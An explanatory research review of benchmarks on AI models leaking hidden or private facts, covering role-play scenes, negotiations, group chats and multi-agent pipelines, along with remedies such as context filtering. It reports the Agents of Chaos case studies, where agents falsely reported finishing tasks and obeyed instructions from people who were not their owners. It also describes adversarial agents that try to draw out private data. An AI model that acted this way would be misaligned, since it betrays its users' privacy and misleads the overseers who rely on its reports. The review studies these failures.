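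The probe came in a separate call, so a correct answer shows that the model can work out what Mira heard, but not that it did so while speaking as her. Some replies do show awareness of the limit. In one, a character says it can't understand a word, then adds that the conversation was something about the parking lot. These models show the curse of knowledge in the dialogue they write, even though they don't attribute their own knowledge to the character when asked. The gap resembles the one in *SimpleToM*, except that here the model writes the character's words.

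*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for knowledge that models have from training. Models played historical and fictional characters and answered questions about things outside the character's world. In 50% of cases, GPT-5.5 correctly denied that its character knew of something, but chose a factual answer over the option to abstain when asked a separate question about the same thing. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 34% of cases. The study used no twins, but further questions confirmed that the models usually knew the facts they revealed.

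### Most proprietary models kept the secret

Zhang also ran six proprietary models and the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using only the question about what was said. The table gives net use in points.

| Model | Foreign speech, language list only | Foreign speech, flag | Foreign speech, sentence | Inaudible speech, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
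| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 |

Five of the six proprietary models never exceeded 9 points. They passed on the content in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't simply withholding information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the record correctly in 96.5% of scenes, so misreading didn't cause most of its leaks either. The flag that helped the open-weight models made Claude Sonnet 5.5 leak more.

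Size alone does not explain the difference between the two groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than the other open-weight models but leaked about as much as they did. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 in one with 9 billion. The smallest model may have leaked less because it understood less of the foreign speech.

### The same restriction in a different format

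Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, leaked unheard speech at 51 points in Zhang's longer prompts but hardly at all in the shorter ones. To find out why, Zhang took the short prompts and swapped in parts of the longer ones. The swaps changed the system prompt, the description of the character, the layout of the scene's record or the companion's question, while the character still could not hear the speech. Net use, in points, changed as follows:

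| Model | Short prompt | Character description | Record layout | Question | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | 21 |

Changing the layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was more sensitive to the character description. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes, so not all models are fragile in this way.

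These four parts don't fully account for the difference between the two sets of prompts. With all four swapped in, Gemma-4-31B leaked in every reply, about twice as often as with the longer prompts that the changes were supposed to imitate. The scenes probably matter too.

If Gemma-4-31B had a stable rule that characters repeat only what they heard, the layout of the record should hardly matter. A developer who tests an agent with one log format and deploys it with another therefore can't be very sure the agent will still respect the limits on what each party can see.

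### Is the model just telling a story?

Zhang suggests the leaks may come from fiction in the training data. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters failed to notice, so a model may continue the scene as if telling the story to someone who should know everything.

To test this, Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for inaudible speech, only 6 points lower than when the models played the character. When they wrote as narrators, who are free to describe everything, the scores were 95 and 97. The author result fits Zhang's explanation but does not establish it, because a general tendency to repeat facts from the context would affect both authors and characters. Even if the models were writing fiction, the reply would still be wrong, because a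 good author would know that this character can't translate Spanish.

The models may have misunderstood what Zhang wanted from them. A system prompt telling them to respect the limits on a character's knowledge roughly halved the leakage in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B but had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed at about 84 points. In a separate test on all the open-weight models, a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, leaving it above 60. Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the leakage, but most of it remains. The rest might come from habits learned from fiction, but the study can't settle this because it has no condition in which the model speaks for a real person in an ordinary work setting.

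A larger change of framing may help more. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a system for simulating students, has the model predict what a particular learner will do next instead of playing the learner. The accuracy of its simulated students was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real students than the best alternative system's was, measured by the distance between distributions, though other parts of the system may have contributed. The model in *HACHIMI-II* can use its knowledge of the right answer to predict where the student will go wrong, whereas Zhang's authors still had to write the character's words.

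### Reasoning before speaking

The open-weight models answered without reasoning, and the proprietary ones used their lowest reasoning setting. Agents often reason before they act, so these rates could overstate the problem. Zhang turned reasoning on for seven open-weight models. Net use for foreign speech did not change, and for inaudible speech it fell by only 8.5 points. Most of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still contained the location.

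Zhang ran only one proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, at high reasoning effort, and only with the language list. Its net use fell from 26 points to 3, while it still shared everything the character was allowed to know. So the objection has some merit for Sonnet, but Zhang answers it for most of the smaller open-weight models.

Reasoning may help less when the knowledge comes from training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between questions whose outcomes were in the models' training data and questions whose outcomes were not, and step-by-step reasoning changed little. The three models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the other six, even though nearly all of their written reasoning was free of later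 facts. The two groups contained different questions, but a comparison on shared questions gave a similar result. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, made much smaller errors than GPT-5.1, whose data did not.

Zhang's models had to check one flag and leave out one sentence, whereas a forecaster has to estimate how likely an event would have seemed to someone who did not know the outcome. The prompt doesn't mark which of the forecaster's impressions come from later information.

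### Giving the model only what the character perceives

The most reliable remedy in Zhang's study was to filter the record before the model saw it. Software kept every event that the character could perceive and replaced the others with what the character would still notice. If Alex hid a glove, for example, the model read only that Alex appeared to put something away.

With the filter, net use of the hidden fact fell from 61 points to zero, which is almost guaranteed when the model never receives the fact. The useful result is that characters were still just as willing to repeat what they were allowed to know. In the four models that took the search test, the hidden fact no longer affected where characters looked, and characters always mentioned the part of an event they could observe. When Zhang deleted the whole event instead, characters mentioned that part in only 32% of replies.

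Asking the model to do the filtering was less reliable. When Zhang told models to list what the character could perceive before answering, net use of the hidden fact fell by 65% on average, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. When models rewrote the record, they often cut too much, and characters' use of permitted private messages fell by 41 points. The software filter avoids both problems if the record is right about who perceived what.

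*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) makes a similar case for removing information instead of asking a model to ignore it. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, with and without the person's race and gender. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers with this information differed from its answers without it by 3.9 on average. When it was asked to answer as if it didn't know the race and gender, the difference grew to 9.2. A fresh copy that receives only the redacted text avoids this problem because it never sees the race or gender. Both models are now old, but the comparison is unusually clean because the researchers could observe each model's actual decisions without the information.

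### Influence without a mention

Zhang's scoring program counts only replies that name an object or a place. The best proprietary models scored near zero, so they did not state the hidden fact, but it may still have influenced their replies in other ways. Zhang did not run the search test on these models.

Two other studies with comparable controls suggest that such influence is common. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who rated obscure real products and organisations, each paired with an invented twin, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the respondents had never heard of the real item, they never claimed to know it. But they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the twins on a seven-point scale, and the difference appeared in all five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models.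 The effect is small, and the control is weaker than Zhang's because the real item and its twin have different names. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference could come from how the names sound.

The control in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) is closer to Zhang's. A model wrote a short story after receiving a secret word and instructions not to mention it or hint at it. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. The reader was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6's stories and 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although the word itself never appeared. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For GPT-5.4's stories, the reader was right 42% of the time,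 reliably below chance, which suggests that GPT-5.4 avoided material related to the secret.

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, largely because models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. A secret word probably influences a model most when it has to choose a topic and the prompt contains little else. Most messages in a negotiation allow less of this influence.

### A character is not an agent

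In Zhang's scenes, one model has all the facts in its context and speaks for a character who should lack some of them. In the van negotiation, by contrast, the buyer's and seller's agents have separate contexts, and the buyer's agent is entitled to use the price limit. Zhang's scenes also have no conflict of interest, because the companion benefits if the character repeats the secret and nobody loses. Net use therefore does not estimate how often a buyer's agent would reveal its limit, and the study leaves this objection unanswered.

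The results apply more directly when one model speaks for several parties from a shared record, as in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, where a single writer scripted both characters. Suppose an online marketplace ran the van sale this way, with the buyer's limit in the record and a flag saying that the seller can't see it. A model that behaved like DeepSeek-V4-Pro might well use the $9,000 limit to set the seller's asking price, yet still answer correctly that the seller doesn't know the limit. The marketplace could check for this by running the same sale with limits of $8,000 and $9,000 and comparing the prices the seller asks before the buyer says anything.

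## Keeping a user's private facts in conversations with others

A personal agent has to decide which of its user's private facts to share, and with whom. The user wants it to know these facts and use them on her behalf, whereas the characters in the role-play experiments should not have known the hidden fact at all.

Most researchers who test whether agents keep users' facts private start from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information, so no fact is private or public in itself. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment. An agent may tell human resources about it, but should not mention it to a colleague who asks whether the employee is free for a meeting.

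The agent has to tell the colleague that the user is unavailable from 10 to 11, without giving the reason, because he might otherwise book the meeting during her appointment. Negotiations make this harder, since the other side can often guess the reason for a constraint. If a buyer has to collect a van by Saturday, the buyer's agent must name the day, and the seller's agent may conclude that the buyer is in a hurry and hold out for more money.

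Early benchmarks based on the theory found that models could state a norm and then break it. ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) tested models with questions about privacy norms, and PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) had them act with tools. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) cites both as evidence of a gap between what models know about privacy and what they do, much like the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. But both benchmarks' tasks were simple, and a model could usually leave out the private fact without doing worse on the task.

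### Negotiating with something to hide

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiation tasks in which the private facts affect the outcome. Three to seven agents have to agree on something like a budget, a university admission or the use of a shared resource. Each agent has facts it may share, facts it should protect, and scores for different outcomes. In each of up to ten rounds, an agent can message some or all of the others, make a proposal, or accept or reject one. The agents reach a deal only if they all accept the same proposal.

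In one task, four agents negotiate a plan to add at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy to a power grid. One agent, Ben, knows about a secret data centre that will raise demand, and exposing it would breach a confidentiality agreement. He tells another negotiator that they can't stall because a "new mega project" is coming, which counts as a full leak. Another agent, Anita, has investors who will pull out unless her project has a grid connection within 24 months. She offers the group 500 megawatts in 24 months and mentions funding, which counts as a hint.

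After each negotiation, GPT-5 read the transcript and answered a yes-or-no question about each private fact, such as whether a reader could infer that a chairman has a personal financial interest in a project. It then graded the leak as none, partial or full. The chairman's agent partially leaks this fact if it says that the project's success would help his finances and career.

Juneja and colleagues ran the tasks with and without an instruction that listed the private facts and the penalties for disclosing them. The table gives the percentage of private facts that agents leaked.

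| Model | Partial or full leaks, no instruction | Partial or full leaks, with instruction | Full leaks, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with the instruction, but the detailed results give 25.0%. The instruction lowered the rates by only 4 to 10 percentage points. If agents leaked only because they didn't know which facts were private, the instruction should have stopped nearly all the leaks.

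Most of the leaks were partial, though, and some of these are hard to avoid. The buyer's agent has to make offers to bargain for the van, and each offer reveals something about its limit. Anita has to ask for a connection within 24 months to get one. Juneja and colleagues checked that each task has a solution if all the agents know the private facts, but this doesn't show that the agents can find it without hinting at those facts. The lowest achievable leak rate is therefore unknown, and full leaks are better evidence of failure than partial ones.

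Some of the benchmark's secrets may not deserve protection. The chairman in the example supports a project because he expects a personal donation from an organisation. Under contextual integrity, there is little reason to hide this conflict of interest from the people deciding on the funding, so an agent that hints at it may be following a better norm than the benchmark's.

Juneja and colleagues also report that agents that leaked more tended to complete more of the task, and they suggest a trade-off between privacy and success. But GPT-5 had the lowest leak rate and generally the highest completion scores. An agent that says more may also leak more and make more progress, without the leaks causing the progress. Few disclosures can have led to a deal, because agents reached a deal in at most 13.5% of negotiations, and those using Claude Opus 4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick never did.

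An earlier version of the benchmark, by Juneja, Albalak and colleagues (2025), had 158 tasks and separately tested whether models could recognise private facts. GPT-4o misclassified private facts as shareable 25.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.6%, compared with an error rate of 10.2% for people. But when the models negotiated under explicit privacy instructions, GPT-4o disclosed private information in 59.9% of cases and Claude in 50.5%, so GPT-4o leaked more often despite being better at recognising private facts. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model's answers about privacy are a poor guide to how well it will protect private information.

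### A question in front of twenty colleagues

In a group chat, an agent has to consider everyone who will read its reply. Ruzzetti and colleagues used a language model to write 562 workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. The assistant's context includes notes about private conversations between its user and particular teammates.

In one group chat, a team is planning weekend shifts. The assistant speaks for Daniel, who has discussed his health condition with Joann, Scott, Kenneth and Mark. When Kathy asks the assistant who can take the weekend shift, it can reply that Daniel has limited availability at weekends, but it should not give the reason. The assistant might wrongly think it can share the reason because its notes show that several teammates already know. But not everyone on the team knows about Daniel's condition, so it is not mutual knowledge,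 let alone common knowledge.

Without any privacy instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the private fact in 39% of its replies and GPT-5.5 in 49%. Five small open-weight models did so in 58% to 69%. A language model judged the replies and counted a reply as a leak only if it clearly conveyed the private fact.

Ruzzetti and colleagues measured the effect of the group by giving seven models the same material in two versions. In one, the whole group would see the reply, and in the other, only the person who had asked would see it. Both versions included a note that the user did not want the readers to learn the fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked the fact in 9.9% of private replies and 23.5% of group replies, and GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% and 26.7%. Only Llama 3.1 8B leaked less in the group, and the difference was slight. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 160 conversations,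 in which case Gemini would have leaked the fact in 22 more group replies than private ones.

The wording of the note may have contributed to the difference, along with the audience. In the private version, the note contained an instruction to avoid the subject with the current reader. In the group version, it listed the people who should not find out, and the assistant had to infer that they would all see the reply. Requiring this extra inference is realistic, but a plain instruction not to mention Daniel's health in the chat might have removed much of the difference.

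*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) found no clear increase in leaks in groups. The eight models tested leaked 16% to 30% of private items in group chats, and 21% to 30% when an agent dealt with one other person on its user's behalf. But the two settings used different scenarios, the groups had only three to six members, and agents in a group could also send private messages. *MuPPET* is better evidence about the effect of an audience because the underlying conversation stays the same.

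### Messages the user never sees

The highest rates in *AgentSocialBench*, 40% to 67%, came from agents that served the same user. For example, a health agent may have to brief a social agent that is planning a hike. The social agent needs to know that a short, shaded trail would be best, but it doesn't need the user's cancer diagnosis.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this kind of oversharing in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, in which a coordinator agent delegates work to another agent. The records typically contain 29 sensitive fields, of which the task requires three. In one audited workflow, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

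Across five models from the GPT-4o generation, when agents divided the work, the final output contained an unnecessary sensitive field in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents contained one in 68.8%. When a single agent did the whole job, its output contained one in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore reduced leaks in the final output but moved more private data within the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 3.3% for outputs and 28.1% for internal messages.

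El Yagoubi and colleagues write that a check of outputs alone would miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is actually a share of all runs. Since 68.9% of runs contained a leak somewhere, the check would miss 41.7/68.9, or about three fifths, of the runs with a leak. Half of the scenarios included attacks, but these are not what makes the internal rate so high, because it was 69.3% in the runs without them. (A small test of four software frameworks without attacks gave only 28% to 35%, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up.)

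*AgentLeak* counts an internal message as a leak even if no outsider reads it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this choice because data-protection laws limit internal sharing to what is necessary, and because someone may later gain access to the messages. These are good reasons to reduce oversharing, but under this definition the 68.8% figure measures exposure to risk, and the coordinator may have been right about who would read its message.

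Internal messages are a more immediate problem when the agents work for different people. In *PiSAs*, a team of users shares one system of agents. Gupta and colleagues labelled every fact in 265 scenarios by whether it is appropriate to use for the task and which users may see it. For example, a user might be allowed to see a colleague's medical appointment even though it would be inappropriate to use it in deciding who gets which assignment. Every task can be solved correctly without a leak, which removes one of the main difficulties in interpreting *MAGPIE*.

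With one agent per user and a strong privacy instruction, Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 11.4% of the facts that were inappropriate to share, and 10.2% of the facts that a user should not see reached that user's agent. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 11.9% and 13.1%. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. Claude Fable 5.1's average rate of passing on such facts in a single run was therefore between about 4% and 11%. Human annotators agreed with only 80.6% of the labels for who may see a fact, so some labels are open to dispute.

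When Gupta and colleagues gave agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol both private notes and a shared store, the agents gathered more of the facts they needed and passed on fewer inappropriate ones in messages. But the share of facts that reached a user who should not see them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. When an agent writes a fact to the shared store, every user's agent can read it, including the agents of users the first agent has not considered.

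### Relevant facts leak most

In another comparison in *PiSAs*, a single agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol had everyone's information and wrote a summary for its own later decision, which nobody else had to read. It seems to have selected facts largely by whether they looked useful. The summary included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for someone's absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision.

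Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2026), in *CONVERSE*, found a similar order in a harsher test. An assistant arranges travel, a house purchase or insurance with a service provider's agent that deliberately tries to obtain private information. Sometimes the provider needs only a less detailed version of a fact. It may need to know that a couple wants a guest room for family visits, for example, but not which relatives visit or how often. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away the targeted details in 94% of attempts in such cases, 83% when the fact was related to insurance but unnecessary, and 58% when it was unrelated.

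Relevance is a sensible first filter, since an agent that ignored it would be useless. Under contextual integrity, the agent must also check whether this recipient may have this version of the fact. The 58% figure for unrelated facts shows that even the relevance filter often fails when someone asks for the fact directly.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Benchmark | Setting | What counts as a leak | Leak rates across models | Does it check what the agent believed the recipient knew? |
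|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues) | 3 to 7 agents negotiate, with private facts listed | A reader can infer all or part of a private fact | 25–56% of facts | No |
| *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti and colleagues) | An assistant answers a question in a 20-person work chat | The reply clearly conveys the fact | 39–69% of replies | Yes, with separate questions about 200 chats |
| *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Two agents process sensitive records | A field that the task does not require appears | Outputs: 3–48% of runs; internal messages: 28–96% | No |
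| *PiSAs* (Gupta and colleagues) | One agent per user in a team, with a privacy instruction | An agent passes on an inappropriate fact, or a fact reaches the wrong user's agent | 9–48% of inappropriate facts; 10–34% of facts hidden from a user | No, the labels say only who may see a fact |
| *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang) | Personal agents coordinate in a group chat | The agent states or hints at a private item | 16–30% of items | No |
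| *ConVerse* (Gomaa and colleagues) | An assistant plans travel with an agent that seeks private data | Listed private details appear in the assistant's messages | 28–89% of attempts | No |

A model's ranking can change from one study to another. GPT-5 leaked less than the other four models in *MAGPIE* but more than the other six in *ConVerse*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leak rates were 51% in *MAGPIE*, 39% in *MuPPET* and 67% in *ConVerse*, and averaging them would not be meaningful.

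One reason is that the percentages have different denominators. A run in *AgentLeak* typically involves 26 fields that the task doesn't require, and a single one is enough for the run to count as a leak. If each field leaked independently with a probability of only 4.4%, the proportion of runs with a leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ ≈ 69%,

about the rate for internal messages. In practice, agents often pass on a whole record at once, so the fields are not independent. But the example shows how a low rate per fact can become a high rate per run.

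The benchmarks also differ in how much a message has to reveal to count as a leak. Ruzzetti and colleagues told their judge to answer "no" if detecting the leak required subtle interpretation, whereas *MAGPIE* and *AgentSocialBench* count hints. The line can be hard to draw even within one benchmark. In Wang and Jiang's hiking example, an agent is allowed to say that the user has "health considerations that limit activity intensity". Saying that she "has medical reasons for needing lighter activity" counts as a partial leak, though a friend would learn much the same from either statement.

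Finally, the service provider's agent in *ConVerse* tries to get the private data, while the agents in *PiSAs* cooperate and have no conflicting goals. A rate from *ConVerse* therefore doesn't estimate what happens with an honest travel agency.

### Three explanations for one leak

Suppose Daniel's assistant tells the whole team that his health rules out weekend shifts. This is a failure of theory of mind only if the assistant had a false belief about its readers, for instance that they all already knew, or that only Kathy would see the reply. It may instead have been right about the readers but unaware that Daniel's health should stay between him and the colleagues he told. Or it may have understood all this and decided that a convincing reason for refusing the shift was worth more to Daniel than his privacy.

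Telling an agent which facts are private helps test whether it leaks them out of ignorance. In *MAGPIE*, this lowered GPT-5's leak rate from 35.1% to 25.0%, so ignorance probably explains some of its leaks. The remaining leaks must have other causes, unless the agent lost track of the instruction during the negotiation. But the comparison can't show whether the agent leaked a fact because it had a false belief about the others or because it deliberately traded the fact away. The agents could write down what they thought the others knew and wanted, and an analyst could look for false beliefs in those notes, but the leak rates don't take the notes into account.

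*MuPPET* comes closest to separating the explanations. For 200 chats, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked each model four kinds of questions, from easy to hard:

- who is taking part in the conversation
- which participants already know the private fact
- whether it would be proper to share the fact with a particular person
- whether it would be proper to share it with the whole group

The question about who already knows is a belief probe. If a model leaked a fact and also failed any of the questions about the same chat, Ruzzetti and colleagues attributed the leak to the easiest question it failed. For the small Llama models, this was mostly the question about who was present. Larger Qwen models more often failed the question about sharing with a particular person. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, most leaks occurred either alongside a wrong answer about the group or without any failed question.

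These results suggest that false beliefs about who knows what are not the main reason the strongest models in the test leak private facts. But the method can assign a leak to the wrong cause. A model that fails a question in 30% of all chats for unrelated reasons would also fail it in about 30% of the chats where it leaks, and the method would count all those leaks as explained. Comparing the failure rate in chats with and without a leak would be a better test. The method also favours simpler explanations, because it assigns each leak to the easiest question the model failed.

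If a model answers all four questions correctly and still reveals Daniel's condition, it may have traded his privacy for a better answer. Or it may have made no such decision, like the models in the role-play tracing study, which repeated hidden facts while correctly denying that the character knew them. To identify a trade, an experimenter would have to vary what the agent gains from disclosure while keeping the fact, the norm and the readers the same. None of the main comparisons in these six benchmarks does this.

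Some indirect evidence suggests that stakes matter. In *AgentSocialBench*, agents disclosed only 8% to 10% of their own users' private items when the users were competing, for example for a job. This was about half the rate in group chats or less, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. Some disclosures clearly work against the user. In an example from the earlier version of *MAGPIE*, a team leader's agent is negotiating for a share of a company's computer chips. In reply to a routine question, it reveals that the team could manage with fewer chips by working overtime. Because this weakens the agent's own case, trying to do the task well doesn't convincingly explain the disclosure, though the agent may have been trying to speed up an agreement.

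*PiSAs* distinguishes two kinds of rule violation, which helps repair a system but reveals less about why the agent broke the rule. When a fact reaches the wrong user, the agent may have misjudged who reads the shared store, or it may have known and shared the fact anyway. A belief probe just before the agent writes an entry could help distinguish these cases.

### Agents with real accounts

All of these benchmarks use invented people, and simulated conversations are tidier than real ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead tested language agents in a live laboratory environment, with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems and memory that persisted between conversations. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes to provoke failures.

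In the report's eleven case studies, some agents disclosed sensitive information, and some followed instructions from people who were not their owners and had no authority to give them. An agent that follows such instructions may correctly recognize that someone doesn't know a secret, yet reveal it because it wrongly treats the request as an order.

In several cases, agents also reported completing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. An owner who wants to know whether her agent disclosed something should therefore check the messages it sent as well as asking it.

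One well-documented case is enough to show that agents with real accounts can disclose sensitive information, and it gives developers a failure to reproduce and fix. But eleven cases cannot show how often such disclosures happen. The researchers were looking for failures and chose representative examples, and some of their other attempts to cause failures did not succeed. The share of the eleven cases that involve disclosure therefore doesn't measure the risk in an ordinary week.

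The cases are also weak evidence about what the agents believed, because we can't tell from a message alone why the agent sent it. To estimate how often agents disclose private facts, an operator would have to record every conversation in which an agent held one, including those with no disclosure. To learn why an agent disclosed a fact, the operator could replay the conversation up to just before the disclosure and ask it who will read its next message, what those readers already know, and whose instructions it is following.

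## Remedies and what they show about the cause

Besides using a belief probe, one way to find out why an agent made a mistake is to repair a single step of its work and see whether the mistake goes away. Suppose one model speaks for both sides of the van sale, and the buyer's $9,000 limit keeps influencing the seller's asking price. If deleting the limit from the model's context fixes this, the model could do the rest of the job but couldn't ignore what it had read. If a written list of who knows what fixes it, the model was bad at keeping track of that. If the model has the list and still uses the limit, the problem is in how it chooses what to say.

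Most repairs change too much at once to isolate a single cause. Deleting the limit means the model no longer has to ignore it or track who knows it, so an improvement alone doesn't show which of the two was the problem. Comparing several versions of the same repair helps.

### Hiding part of the story

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, made such a comparison with a method called SimToM. The model first reads a story and lists the events that a character knows about. It then answers a second prompt that contains only those events and the question. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions from ToMi and from BigToM, a set of more natural stories that GPT-4 helped to write. Each question has two possible answers.

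| What GPT-3.5 had in front of it when it answered | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| The full story | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| The full story, with step-by-step reasoning | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| The full story, with instructions to list what the character knows and then answer | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Only the events it had listed in a separate prompt | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Only the events that a person had selected | 96% | 96% |

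The 96% score is weak evidence about belief reasoning, because once somebody has deleted Anne's move from the story, the model just has to find the marble's only remaining location. The comparison between one prompt and two is more useful. GPT-3.5 had to work out what the character knew in both versions, but only the two-prompt version removed the rest of the story before it answered. That raised its scores by 20 to 22 points, which is good evidence that it had trouble ignoring text it could identify as unknown to the character. It also made errors in tracking what the character knew, since scores rose another 15 to 26 points when a person selected the known events. Using two prompts was not enough by itself, since accuracy fell to 31.8% and 37.3% when the first prompt asked for general reasoning instead of a list of known events.

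The filter raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 25.5% to 87.8% but lowered it on the other questions. The percentages fit a sample of 400 false-belief questions and 600 others, which implies that accuracy on the others must have dropped from about 94% to 88%. Presumably GPT-4 sometimes filtered out an event that the character had seen or that the question was about.

SimToM needs no trusted record of who saw what, because the model does the filtering itself, but the text must contain everything relevant. Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions about everyday situations, including one from a blog post about an unanswered message. For these, the model had to infer the other person's perspective rather than remove facts that person didn't know, and it often made things up. Software can filter more reliably than the model if it has a correct record. In Zhang's role-play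 scenes, such filtering reduced the use of hidden facts to zero.

### Three messages about a van

Suppose the buyer also hires a mechanic, who has an agent of his own. The software that delivers messages records who receives each one.

| Message | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Mechanic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer tells her agent to pay no more than $9,000 | Has seen it | Has not | Has not |
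| 2. The seller's agent tells both other agents that the price is $9,400 and that they may inspect the van | Has seen it | Wrote it | Has seen it |
| 3. The mechanic's agent tells the buyer's agent that the gearbox needs $700 of work | Has seen it | Has not | Wrote it |

A filter that goes by this record would produce these contexts:

| Agent | Filtered context |
|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | The limit, the asking price and the gearbox fault |
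| Seller's agent | The asking price |
| Mechanic's agent | The asking price and the gearbox fault |

If one model writes for all three agents, the filter keeps the $9,000 out of anything the model writes for the seller. For the agents to reason about each other's beliefs, the filter also has to keep the list of recipients with each message. Otherwise, the seller's agent cannot tell that the mechanic's agent also knows the price. The seller's agent offered the inspection, so it may also know that the mechanic has reported something. Deleting every trace of message 3 would hide that, so it would be better to replace the message with a note that a report exists.

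The filter fails for the buyer's agent because that agent has seen all three messages, so the filter removes none of them. The agent must still write to the seller's agent without revealing the limit. The operator could give it only message 2 while it writes. It would then be unable to leak the limit, but it would also have no reason to refuse $9,400, no gearbox fault to bargain with, and no way to recognise a question meant to draw out the limit.

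One compromise is to divide the work between two agents. The first reads all three messages and chooses an offer, say $9,000 − $700 = $8,300. The second sees only message 2 and the offer, and writes the reply. The second agent cannot state the limit, but a seller who learned of the repair estimate and guessed the rule could still work out the limit by adding $700 to the offer.

### Splitting the job among agents

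Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *1-2-3 Check*, divided a similar job among three agents. In their tests on ConfAIde, people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague along with ordinary business. The colleague joins later, and the model has to write a summary that includes the business and leaves out the secret. One agent lists what happened, a checker sorts the items into private and public, and a writer produces the summary. The checker passes on either all the items with the secrets labelled or only the items it considers public. The writer usually has the meeting transcript as well. These are the results for GPT-4o, as percentages of summaries:

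| Set-up | Leaks the secret | Omits public facts | Does either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent that follows all the steps itself | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents, secrets labelled | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Three agents, secrets removed | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Three agents, secrets labelled, no transcript for the writer | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
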